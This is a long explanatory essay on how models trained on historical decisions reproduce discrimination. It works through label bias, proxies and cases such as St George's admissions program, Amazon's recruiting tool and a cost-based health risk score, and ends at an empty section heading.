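# How learning from historical data reproduces past discrimination, and what the right to non-discrimination requires

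## How a model learns from records, and why its results are taken as objective

Employers, banks, universities, hospitals and police forces keep records of their decisions about people and what happened afterwards. Many use these records to build statistical models, which estimate from a new person's details how their case is likely to turn out. If past decisions disadvantaged women or an ethnic minority, the model can reproduce that disadvantage, even if nobody intends it and the model isn't given anyone's sex or race. The right to non-discrimination, which human rights treaties and national statutes protect, forbids treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, religion, disability or age. This right is difficult to apply to a model's estimate, partly because there may be no prejudiced official to identify.

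### Training on records

Training turns records into a model. The records form a table in which each row is a past case. Most columns hold features, the information the model may use. One column holds the target label, the recorded outcome the model has to predict. The six college applicants below are invented.

| Applicant | Exam points | Home district | Invited to interview? (target label) |
|---|---|---|---|
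| A | 28 | North | Yes |
| B | 28 | South | No |
| C | 24 | North | Yes |
| D | 24 | South | No |
| E | 32 | South | Yes |
| F | 20 | North | No |

Training software searches for a rule that predicts the label from the features with as few mistakes as possible. A and B have the same exam points but different outcomes, so no pass mark can get both right, and the best one gets four of the six rows right. If the software may also use the home district, it can get all six. One such rule adds six points to the exam points for a northern address and invites everyone whose total (the score) reaches 30 (the cut-off). Under this rule, a new applicant with 26 exam points gets an interview if she lives in the north (32 points) and a rejection if she lives in the south (26).

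The software gave the district its six points without being told that the district matters, because the selectors' past choices are easier to reproduce with it than without it. The table does not show why the selectors favoured the north. Perhaps they had found that northern schools taught better, or perhaps they disliked southerners, and the software cannot tell which. Real models may use hundreds of features and millions of rows, and the score is often an estimated probability, but success still means matching the last column. As Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, the computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth".

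### The claim to objectivity

Deciding in this way has serious arguments in its favour. An admissions tutor reading two hundred files may be tired by the end, and may favour applicants who resemble her. A fixed rule gives identical files the same score whoever is on duty, and is not swayed by dislike of an applicant. Its weights are based on more cases than any one person will see, so a few unusual ones barely change them, and anyone with access can test the rule on old files and count the mistakes. Barocas and Selbst, who are mostly critics, accept much of this. They say data mining (their term for finding usable patterns in large sets of records) can give decisions a stronger empirical basis and leave less room for one person's prejudice. They add that some recruitment tools have used unusual sources of data to find skilled people whom employers had overlooked because they lacked the right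 credentials, and that these tools have made workforces more diverse.

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine *Wired*, wrote that "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." In *Critical Questions for Big Data*, boyd and Crawford (2012) reject this claim. They describe big data as partly a mythology, the belief that large data sets yield a higher form of knowledge with an "aura of truth, objectivity, and accuracy". People interpret data when they decide what to measure and, in cleaning it, which attributes to count and which to ignore. A large data set is also not necessarily representative, and to judge whether it is, one has to know where the data came from. Very large sets also contain coincidental correlations, and boyd and Crawford cite a demonstration that butter production in Bangladesh tracked the S&P 500, an index of American share prices.

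They were writing mainly about research on social media, and the butter example is arguably the less worrying kind of error, since new data will usually expose a coincidence. The patterns in an institution's files tend to be real. In the invented table, a million more rows from the same selectors would only confirm the northern advantage. A large sample helps rule out chance, but the records still come from the institution's staff, who chose whom to admit, what to write down and what to count as success, so ten million of their decisions give a very precise estimate of how they have behaved.

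*The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020), drawing on the work of historians, describes a version of this dispute over American life insurance in the 1880s. Cooperative insurers charged every policyholder the same rate regardless of age, health or race. From 1881 two corporations, Prudential and Metropolitan, gave Black policyholders worse terms, and when civil rights activists objected, the companies pointed to the difference in average death rates. In 1884 Julius C. Chappelle, a Black member of the Massachusetts legislature, proposed a bill to forbid the practice. Its opponents cited mortality statistics, while Chappelle and his allies spoke of the prospect that Black Americans would achieve equality. The bill passed, and five other states enacted similar ones.

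The companies' figures may well have been accurate counts. But many of the people counted had been born into slavery, and using their deaths to price the next generation's policies assumed that conditions would stay much the same. So an accurate record can still be a poor justification for what an institution does with it.

Insurers revived their side of the argument in the 1970s under the name "actuarial fairness", the principle that each person should pay for her own risk. When civil rights and feminist groups attacked the way insurers sorted customers, the industry presented the sorting as objective, apolitical calculation. By the early 1980s it had defeated a federal bill for unisex insurance. Fair, Isaac & Company, which sold credit scorecards, used similar language in the same decade to fend off a law that would have banned such scorecards. Ochigame is openly hostile to these firms.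 Their commercial motive is a reason to ask who made the records and for what purpose, though it does not make their claims false.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

At St George's Hospital Medical School in London, the records that mattered contained only the opinions of staff, whereas an insurer's table of deaths counts events. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an admissions assessor, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants on their written applications, and about 70 percent of those who reached an interview received an offer, so the first screening decided most people's chances. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors, so that every applicant would get exactly the same evaluation.

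Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote rules to imitate them, and in 1979 had the program and the human assessors grade the same applicants. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, report that he kept modifying the program until its results showed a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all of the initial selection. Franglen had done by hand what training software does automatically, using the panel's gradings as the target label and adjusting the weights until the output closely matched them.

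Some of those weights concerned race and sex. The national application form did not ask about race, so the program classed applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" based on their surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that having a non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, and that being a woman lowered it by three on average.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by accident in November 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), he describes passing an open office door while an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier asked Evans to mark the applicant on the screen as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When the same file was marked female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. Lower scores were better, so the first candidate would get an interview and the second would not. Researchers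 call this kind of test a correspondence experiment. It changes only the signs of group membership in a file and compares the decisions. Collier was writing 34 years later, but his numbers are credible because the 18-point gap is exactly the sum of the two penalties.

Several people had a chance to stop it. By Collier's account, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. When Evans raised the matter in 1984, his manager told him to keep it confidential. Staff who later examined the rules noticed that they gave weight to name and place of birth, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. When Collier confronted him, he replied, "It used to be worse." *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) records the school's position that it had no idea the program contained a racial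 element and that nobody had raised the point in any review, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence.

The discrimination was not visible in the school's intake either. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants had come in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill places still vacant after the exam results, compared with 11% of Caucasians. Applicants whom the program had marked down got the grades they needed and entered that way. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, holds that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people in the end. At St George's, that weak relationship hid the discrimination, because anyone who looked only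 at the student body would have thought the school did rather well.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced British race relations law. In 1988 the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in admissions. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school interviewed only about 500 applicants a year, and if those 60 had been interviewed and had fared like the others, about 40 of them would have received offers.

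The Commission chose not to serve a formal notice on the school, which had cooperated and offered places to three people it had earlier turned down. It criticised staff who did not know what the program contained, as well as those who knew and said nothing. It also recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national form, since without a count of applicants by race nobody could tell whether a school was turning some groups away. National monitoring of applicants by race began in 1990.

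Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system. They are probably right, but the agreement figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If the program and the panel agreed on 90 to 95 percent of files, they differed on 100 to 200 of every 2,000. That is more than the 60 at issue, so the program could have been somewhat harsher or milder than the panel without the figure showing it. Franglen's statement that he took the rules from past admissions is better evidence.

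The administrators had taken the same figure as proof that a computer could replace the selectors. They had tested how well the program copied the panel's decisions, but nobody had checked the decisions themselves. Being scored by a program did help the applicants in one respect. IEEE Spectrum notes that discrimination was common in British universities at the time, and St George's was caught because the program had turned its habits into explicit weights that investigators could read.

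### Three meanings of "bias"

A statistician, a newspaper and a court might mean different things by calling Franglen's program biased. In statistics, bias is an estimate's tendency to miss the true value in the same direction, so whether a model is biased depends on what it is supposed to estimate. The program had little bias as a forecast of the panel's gradings, but it was badly biased as a measure of who would make a good doctor. Comparing its results with the panel's could not have revealed that second bias.

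In public debate, "bias" often means that results differ between groups. Such a difference can exist without any error. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon leave their jobs and found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, an employer who screens by distance may turn away more applicants of one race even though the prediction is sound. Evolv dropped the factor, but other companies kept using it.

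Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion that depends on the rule being applied. The program at St George's directly lowered people's scores for their race and sex, which British law forbade. A neutral criterion such as commuting distance is harder to judge. Under Title VII, the main US statute on employment discrimination, the inquiry starts with a gap between groups. The employer may then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary to the business, and the claimant may respond that a less discriminatory alternative exists. European law treats such neutral rules under the heading of indirect discrimination. A vendor who shows that a model is accurate has therefore addressed bias in the statistical sense, but may not have addressed the other two senses.

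### Where data mining can go wrong

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), the law review article on which their testimony draws, Barocas and Selbst argue that discrimination by such models is almost always an unintended product of the process, which makes its source unusually hard to find or to explain to a court. The testimony goes through that process in order, starting with how the problem is defined. An employer who wants "good" employees has to define the word by something measurable, such as sales, length of service or a manager's rating. Reasonable people will disagree about which measure to choose, and each choice can affect groups differently. One American health-care program, for example, predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their need for it.

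The examples a model learns from can mislead it in two ways. First, past prejudice may have shaped them. If managers have marked down disabled workers who performed as well as others, the model will associate disability with poor work. Second, the examples may include too few people from some groups. For example, a firm may have few older employees, and those who excel may have come to the job by a different route from their younger colleagues. A model that learns mostly from the younger employees will attach little value to that route.

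The features can also be too coarse, a problem that Barocas and Selbst call granularity. The reputation of an applicant's university may be a weak indicator of job skills, and members of some protected groups attend the most prestigious universities less often, so a model that relies on reputation will misjudge them more than others. Because better information costs money and the university's name is free, even an employer without any prejudice may have a sound financial reason to keep relying on reputation.

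Last on the list are proxies, features that carry information about a protected characteristic, such as Evolv's commuting distance. Barocas and Selbst admit they see no obvious way to determine how closely a feature must track race before it becomes worrying, or how relevant to the job it must be before an employer may use it anyway. They also mention that an employer could deliberately look for proxies to hide an intention to discriminate. They consider this the lesser danger, because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a bigoted employer gains little from such an expensive method.

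Barocas and Selbst then sort these failures by whether the model is "not good enough" or "too good". Coarse features and people missing from the data make a model inaccurate for some groups, which existing US law can in theory address fairly easily. A model that predicts well from a proxy is accurate because the inequality it has picked up is real, and better data will only make it track that inequality more closely. Barocas and Selbst warn that when past intentional discrimination has shaped the records, there is often no obvious way to adjust them. Their list covers a single round of training, from old records to a score. Once an institution acts on the score, it also begins to determine which records it will have for the next round.

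## Labels that record past decisions: admissions, hiring and health care

A university wants to know which applicants will do well, and a hospital wants to know which patients most need help. Nobody has measured ability or need for everyone in the files, and the university has no exam results for the applicants it rejected. So the institution trains its model on something its staff recorded, such as a selector's score, a hiring decision or a bill. St George's used the panel's gradings.

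Any such stand-in differs from the quantity it is meant to measure by some amount in each case. If these errors are random, they tend to cancel out over many records, and the model still learns roughly the right pattern. Label bias is an error that differs systematically between groups. Suppose selectors mark every woman one point too low. A model trained on those marks learns to predict lower marks for women, or for people whose files have features associated with being a woman. Adding more records will not expose the error, and neither will testing the model against labels from the same source. On such a test, a model that reproduces the error does better than one that corrects it.

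### How much of the gap a model inherits

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, derived a formula for how much of such a gap ends up in a model. They tested it on 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 round. Admissions officers had scored each application between 4 and 20 points, with most between 10 and 17. Since nobody knows the applicants' true quality, the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then raised each man's score and lowered each woman's by a random amount that averaged *b* points, trained models on the altered scores, and compared the results with the original scores.

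The models worked from embeddings, long lists of numbers into which software converts a text. Each applicant's résumé, essays, letters and transcripts became about 1,000 numbers. The researchers withheld gender. To measure bias they ran a correspondence experiment like Collier's, using language models to produce a male and a female version of every file with different names, pronouns, titles and clubs. A model's bias is the average score it gives the male versions minus the average for the female ones. The formula is:

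bias of the model = baseline bias + (men's average label error − women's average label error) × gender signal

The baseline is the bias the model would have if it had learned from the true scores. The gender signal measures how much the files reveal about gender. It is the average increase in the estimated probability that an applicant is a man when the male version of the file replaces the female version. It is 0 if the files reveal nothing about gender and 1 if they reveal it completely.

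The multiplication arises because the model is not given gender directly, so it cannot add the men's error to the men's rows and the women's error to the women's. It fits the spoiled labels most closely by adding a blend of the two errors, weighted by the probability that the file belongs to a man. A file that is 90% likely to be a man's gets 90% of the men's bonus and 10% of the women's penalty. Switching the names and pronouns changes that probability and therefore the predicted score.

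With *b* = 1, men's labels are one point too high on average and women's one point too low, a difference of two points. The gender signal in these files was 0.912 and the baseline was −0.67. The model therefore favours men by −0.67 + 2 × 0.912 = 1.15 points, on a scale where seven points separate most of the weak applicants from most of the strong ones. The biases Isley and colleagues measured matched the formula almost perfectly for every *b* they tried, from 0 to 2.5. When they simulated admitting the top fifth, the share of women fell steeply as *b* rose and was close to zero at 2.5. The quality of the class, judged by the original scores, also fell, because weaker men took the places of stronger women.

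In the baseline, a model trained on the original, unspoiled scores gave the male version of a file 0.67 points less than the female version of the same file. The researchers think the embeddings caused this gap, rather than admissions officers favouring women. The women in this pool may have had stronger academic records in ways that the embeddings captured badly. If so, the officers, who read the transcripts, would have rewarded those records. The model, lacking that information but able to detect signs of gender, would have added the women's average advantage to the score of every file that looked female. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. When the researchers added detailed measures of past academic performance, the gap almost disappeared, which is good evidence for their explanation.

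The two parts of the formula can have opposite signs, and here they cancel when *b* is about 0.37. A correspondence experiment would then find no bias in a model trained on labels that overrate men and underrate women by more than a third of a point on average. The exact arithmetic depends on the assumption that the label error varies with gender and nothing else in the file. Real selectors might be harsher on some women than on others. The multiplication would then no longer hold, though the researchers expect the general pattern to remain.

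### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known hiring case is usually described as one of biased labels, but the distinction between the two parts of the formula makes that less certain. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five anonymous people familiar with the project. From 2014 a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, which rated candidates from one to five stars. The models covered some 50,000 terms and were trained on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés,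 such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to those terms. That could have reduced the gender signal only slightly, because the models still used tens of thousands of other terms. Dastin's informants said the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

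Goodman, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the usual explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*. Goodman argues that software that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. Presumably few of Amazon's engineers had attended the women's colleges, so attending one counted against an applicant.

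Isley and colleagues suggest that omitted information could have produced the same penalty even if the labels were unbiased. If the résumé terms left out some quality that mattered for the job and was more common among the men in the files, the models would have treated the word "women's" as a sign that it was missing. Some of the reported details fit this explanation. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as writing various kinds of code, so they may have had poor information about competence. They also often recommended unqualified people, and the results were almost random.

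All of these details are also compatible with biased past hiring, and neither explanation can be confirmed without knowing which outcome the models had to predict, which Dastin does not report. To tell the two apart, Amazon would have had to give the models better evidence of candidates' work and see whether the penalty shrank, as it did with the academic records. Either explanation would have looked the same to a woman whose résumé lost a star, but to fix the models Amazon would have needed to correct the labels in one case and add information about candidates in the other.

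### A health score trained on cost

In health care, researchers can check the label more directly by comparing a score with the diagnoses and laboratory results in patients' medical records. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the scores that a commercial algorithm had given to primary care patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. Hospitals and insurers use such scores to choose people for care management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex illnesses. This hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it asked their doctors to consider the programme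 for them.

The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, as well as details such as age and sex. It did not use race. Its target label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explained that cost is an appealing label because it sums up many health needs in one number and is available in many data sets without any cleaning.

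At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. To measure how this gap affected enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients whom the hospital would enrol automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no model can predict perfectly, so 46.5% is more useful as a measure of the gap than as a target for a repaired model.

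Yet the score was well calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked the algorithm against its own label would have found little wrong. The Society of Actuaries had also used accuracy in predicting cost to compare ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one.

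The bias arose because the score used cost to measure need. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care that go with poverty, such as transport, child care and jobs that leave no time for appointments. They also cite mistrust of the health system, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when the researchers had assigned them a Black doctor. When two equally ill patients have different costs, a score that predicts both costs accurately ranks the patient with the lower cost below the other.

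The doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from people with similar scores, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted illness had been picked within the same bands of scores.

The researchers did not name the product, but GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identified it as Impact Pro, sold by a division of UnitedHealth Group. New York's financial and health regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." The researchers' figures support this claim, but hospitals were using the prediction to decide who needed care.

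### Changing the label

Cost was a defensible label because care management programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients who will cost the most might well gain the most. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programmes mainly save money by preventing emergencies, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. They trained three new models on the same hospital's data, in the same way and again excluding race, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and one the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

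| Target label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model performs best on its own label, and none performs terribly on the others. A developer could have defended any of the three, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first to the last. The condition count is still an imperfect record, because people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. It is also still an assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme.

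When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on its national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and changed nothing else in the model. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This was an experiment, and they hoped to build the change into a later version of the product.

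Other researchers have since turned the lesson into general advice. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, consensus recommendations from the STANDING Together group, recommends that those who document a health dataset flag labels at high risk of bias, and its explanation of labels includes cost as a stand-in for need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* offers a measure, AEquity, that compares how learnable different groups' data are. In the high-risk group, AEquity differed clearly between Black and White patients when the label was total cost, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero when the label was chronic conditions. A developer could use this measure to choose between labels before hospitals rely on the model, provided that data for a better label have been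 recorded.

Large payment systems are still based on past spending. In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers an amount for each person they enrol, adjusted by a regression formula. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that because these payments follow spending patterns, they can perpetuate gaps caused by poor access and missed diagnoses. Researchers tested two changes on the claims of more than 4.3 million people: building fair spending targets for certain racial and ethnic groups into the formula, and adjusting the payments afterwards. According to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, modifying the formula can make payments fairer without sacrificing overall accuracy. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, warns that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are developing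 ways to detect unequal results, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements.

### When more information makes predictions worse

Many institutions have no better label to switch to, but they can still choose which features the model uses. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that the usual advice to include every available feature can fail when the label is biased. That advice assumes that useful information improves a prediction and that training will ignore the rest.

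Their main example is a model that predicts arrests because nobody can observe crimes directly. Take two people with four past arrests each, the first from a heavily policed neighbourhood and the second from a lightly policed one. If the police catch one in two offences in the first neighbourhood and one in ten in the second, the first person has probably committed about eight offences and the second about forty. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, the first person will probably also offend less in future. But that person is more likely to be arrested again, because people's habits change while the police presence stays. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

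The general result compares a model with an extra feature to one without it. Both learn from the biased label, and the comparison concerns their average squared error on the true outcome:

added error = movement − 2 × agreement

Movement is the variance in predictions that the extra feature creates among people who are alike on all the other features, so it is never negative. Agreement is the covariance of those predictions with the true outcome among the same people. Adding the feature improves the model only if agreement exceeds half of the movement. If the feature pushes predictions in the wrong direction, agreement is negative and the model is certain to get worse. When errors in the label are purely random, the conventional advice holds and extra information generally helps.

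Agreement depends on the true outcome, which nobody has data on. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county and simulated future offences under a range of assumptions. The model that left out neighbourhood did better whenever they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again. It did worse when they assumed a strong enough relationship in the opposite direction. It was not possible to tell from the arrest data which assumption was right.

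In health care, they could check this using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 features and the other on 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details such as age, sex and race. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients. A hospital that had only cost data as a training label could therefore have chosen patients better by removing those features.

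This is consistent with the admissions study, where adding academic records removed a bias. Those records bore on the quality that the officers were looking for, whereas past spending mostly helps to predict the part of cost that has little to do with illness.

### Scoring applicants on a rubric

Isley and colleagues based their remedy on this distinction. They built the model's inputs only from information that admissions staff considered relevant, rather than removing suspect information from the embeddings. They worked with the staff to draw up 396 measures: 14 of essay quality, 8 of work history, 39 of the recommendation letters and 335 of academic performance, including grades in particular courses. They used language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series to score every application on each measure, then trained an ordinary regression on the scores.

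They compared the result with several ways of cleaning up the embeddings. One was to rewrite the files in gender-neutral language first. Given a man's file and a woman's, a model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time from the original embeddings and 81.2% of the time after the rewriting, so it could still reproduce the label bias. Another method averages the predictions for the male and female versions of each file, which guarantees that a correspondence experiment will find no gender difference. However, it also cancels the baseline tilt towards women, and if that tilt reflected academic strengths that the embeddings had missed, the averaging removes credit that women had earned.

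The models trained on the rubric had almost no measured bias at any level of male advantage, which was expected because changing names and pronouns does not change a calculus grade. The makeup of the admitted classes is better evidence. Across the whole range of *b*, the rubric models admitted the classes with the best gender balance and the highest original scores. Models that combined the rubric with the embeddings matched the spoiled labels more closely but the original scores less closely, as the theory of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues predicts.

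The setting suited the method because the officers' scores were treated as correct, and the same admissions office helped write the rubric, so the rubric was likely to contain most of what mattered. An employer whose managers disagree about what good work looks like would find the method harder to use. Writing the rubric took repeated meetings with staff and observation of their committees, and people then had to check the language models' scores by hand.

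A rubric does not correct the labels either, and they still determine how much each measure counts. In the researchers' example, women have done more public service and past selectors marked women down, so the model learns to give public service too little weight. A woman with ten years of public service will then lose points under a rubric that doesn't mention sex, and changing the name on her file will not reveal why.

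## Why deleting race and sex does not remove them: housing, insurance, advertising and school grades

Public service in that example is a proxy for sex. Computer scientists call it "fairness through unawareness" when a developer leaves race or sex out of a model and expects that to make it fair. This fails when the other features contain the same information, a problem researchers call redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early technical paper on the subject, warned that when a firm bases decisions on months or years of online activity, membership of a group may be "embedded holographically in the history". No single entry reveals the person's group, and the firm may never notice that its data contains this information.

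### A lender that sees only the postcode

Suppose a bank has two groups of applicants, Greens and Blues, equal in number and equally likely to repay. Its loan officers approved 70% of Greens and 50% of Blues. Most Greens (80%) live in one postcode and most Blues (80%) in another. The bank deletes group membership from its files and trains a model to predict approval from the postcode alone.

Four in five applicants from the Green postcode are Green, so the past approval rate there was 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66%. In the Blue postcode it was 54%. The model predicts one of these two figures for everybody, depending on their address. The average prediction for Greens is 0.8 × 66 + 0.2 × 54 = 63.6%, and for Blues it is 56.4%. That leaves a gap of 7.2 points, over a third of the original 20, although nothing in the data mentions the groups. (The sum assumes that the officers treated members of the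 same group alike wherever they lived.)

The model could also use other features that are as weak as the postcode, such as a person's phone network or favourite supermarket. In this example, each feature points to the right group for 80% of people, and within a group the features are unrelated to each other.

| Number of such features | Gap between the average predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 points |
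| 2 | 10.6 points |
| 3 | 13.2 points |
| 5 | 16.2 points |
| 10 | 19.0 points |

One Green feature makes it four times as likely that an applicant is Green as Blue. Three of them make it 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as likely, and the model's prediction for that applicant is almost the full 70%. Real features overlap, so each new one usually adds less information than in the table, but real files contain far more than ten features. A model could correctly infer gender 99.6% of the time from the text of the admissions files in the previous section.

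The model learns to use these clues because they reduce its errors in predicting past approvals. If it had been trained to predict repayment, on which the two groups are equal, the postcode would not have helped and the model would have given it no weight.

A cut-off can make the gap much wider. If the bank approves everyone with a prediction of at least 60%, it accepts every applicant from the Green postcode and rejects every applicant from the Blue one. It then approves 80% of Greens and 20% of Blues, a gap three times as wide as the one the loan officers left.

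Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025) used seven common datasets to test how label bias and proxies interact. They first trained a model to predict the protected characteristic from the other features, and measured how often it ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chest X-rays revealed a patient's sex almost perfectly (0.998), and US census records on income revealed a person's sex well (0.93). A census dataset on employment revealed race rather poorly (0.68).

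The researchers then changed 20% of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes in the training data to unfavourable ones, and tested the models on unaltered data. In the income data, the share of high earners the models correctly identified was already 8 percentage points higher for men than for women, and the change widened this gap to 21 points. In the employment data, the equivalent gap between races stayed at 5 points. The changed labels did less damage when the researchers removed the features most closely tied to the protected characteristic.

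Removing proxies can help, but it is hard to remove them all. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) reports an experiment that removed gender and race from the data and, in one version, also the features most correlated with them. The weakly related features that remained could still reveal the protected characteristic, and the models became less accurate without becoming fairer.

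### Features that do two jobs

The postcode in the bank example helps predict approval only because it indicates the applicant's group. Within each group, Green or Blue, applicants had the same chance of approval in either postcode. If a statistician puts the group back into the model, the postcode's weight falls to zero.

Regulators use this idea to test insurers. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes an approach from Colorado's insurance regulator in which an analyst adds customers' race to a statistical model of an insurer's decisions and checks how the weights of the other variables change. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, used the same logic in 2007 to investigate credit-based scores in car insurance. A simpler test measures only how well the variables predict race. If they predict it well, they could stand in for race, but the test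 doesn't show how far a particular pricing model uses them that way.

Many features, such as smoking status, both indicate a person's group and help predict the outcome independently of it. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) simulated an insurer whose male and female customers smoked at different rates. When the insurer left gender out of its model, the premiums were still discriminatory, because the model attributed part of the effect of gender to smoking.

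In an invented example, a woman who doesn't smoke costs her insurer £200 a year. Smoking adds £100 to anyone's cost, and being a man adds £120. There are as many men as women, and 60% of the men smoke but only 20% of the women, so three-quarters of smokers are men, compared with a third of non-smokers. A model that doesn't use sex charges each group its average cost, which is £390 for smokers and £240 for non-smokers. The difference is £150, although smoking adds only £100. The other £50 arises because smokers are more likely to be men, and a woman who smokes pays it too.

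The insurer can remove that £50 by including sex in the training data, so that the model learns the separate effects of smoking and sex. It then charges each customer the average of what they would pay as a man and as a woman, which is £360 for smokers and £260 for non-smokers. Men and women with the same smoking habits pay the same, as EU law has required since a 2011 court ruling, and the insurer collects as much money as before. The bank could likewise train its model on group as well as postcode and average the predictions for the two groups, which would give every applicant 60%.

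Men in the insurance example would still pay £40 more than women on average, because more of them smoke. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) makes the general point that avoiding proxy discrimination does not guarantee equal prices across groups, or vice versa. People have to judge whether the difference in smoking is a fair reason to charge men more, because no calculation can settle it.

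The method also needs data that many firms don't hold. US mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, but *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes this as a notable exception, and tests of insurers increasingly rely on race guessed from names and addresses. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can be fair across the guessed groups but unfair across the actual ones. A firm that avoids collecting data on race to look neutral therefore makes it harder to check whether it is neutral.

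A proxy is hard to distinguish from a legitimate predictor partly because a feature may predict the outcome in its own right today as a result of how institutions treated a group in the past.

### Redlined neighbourhoods

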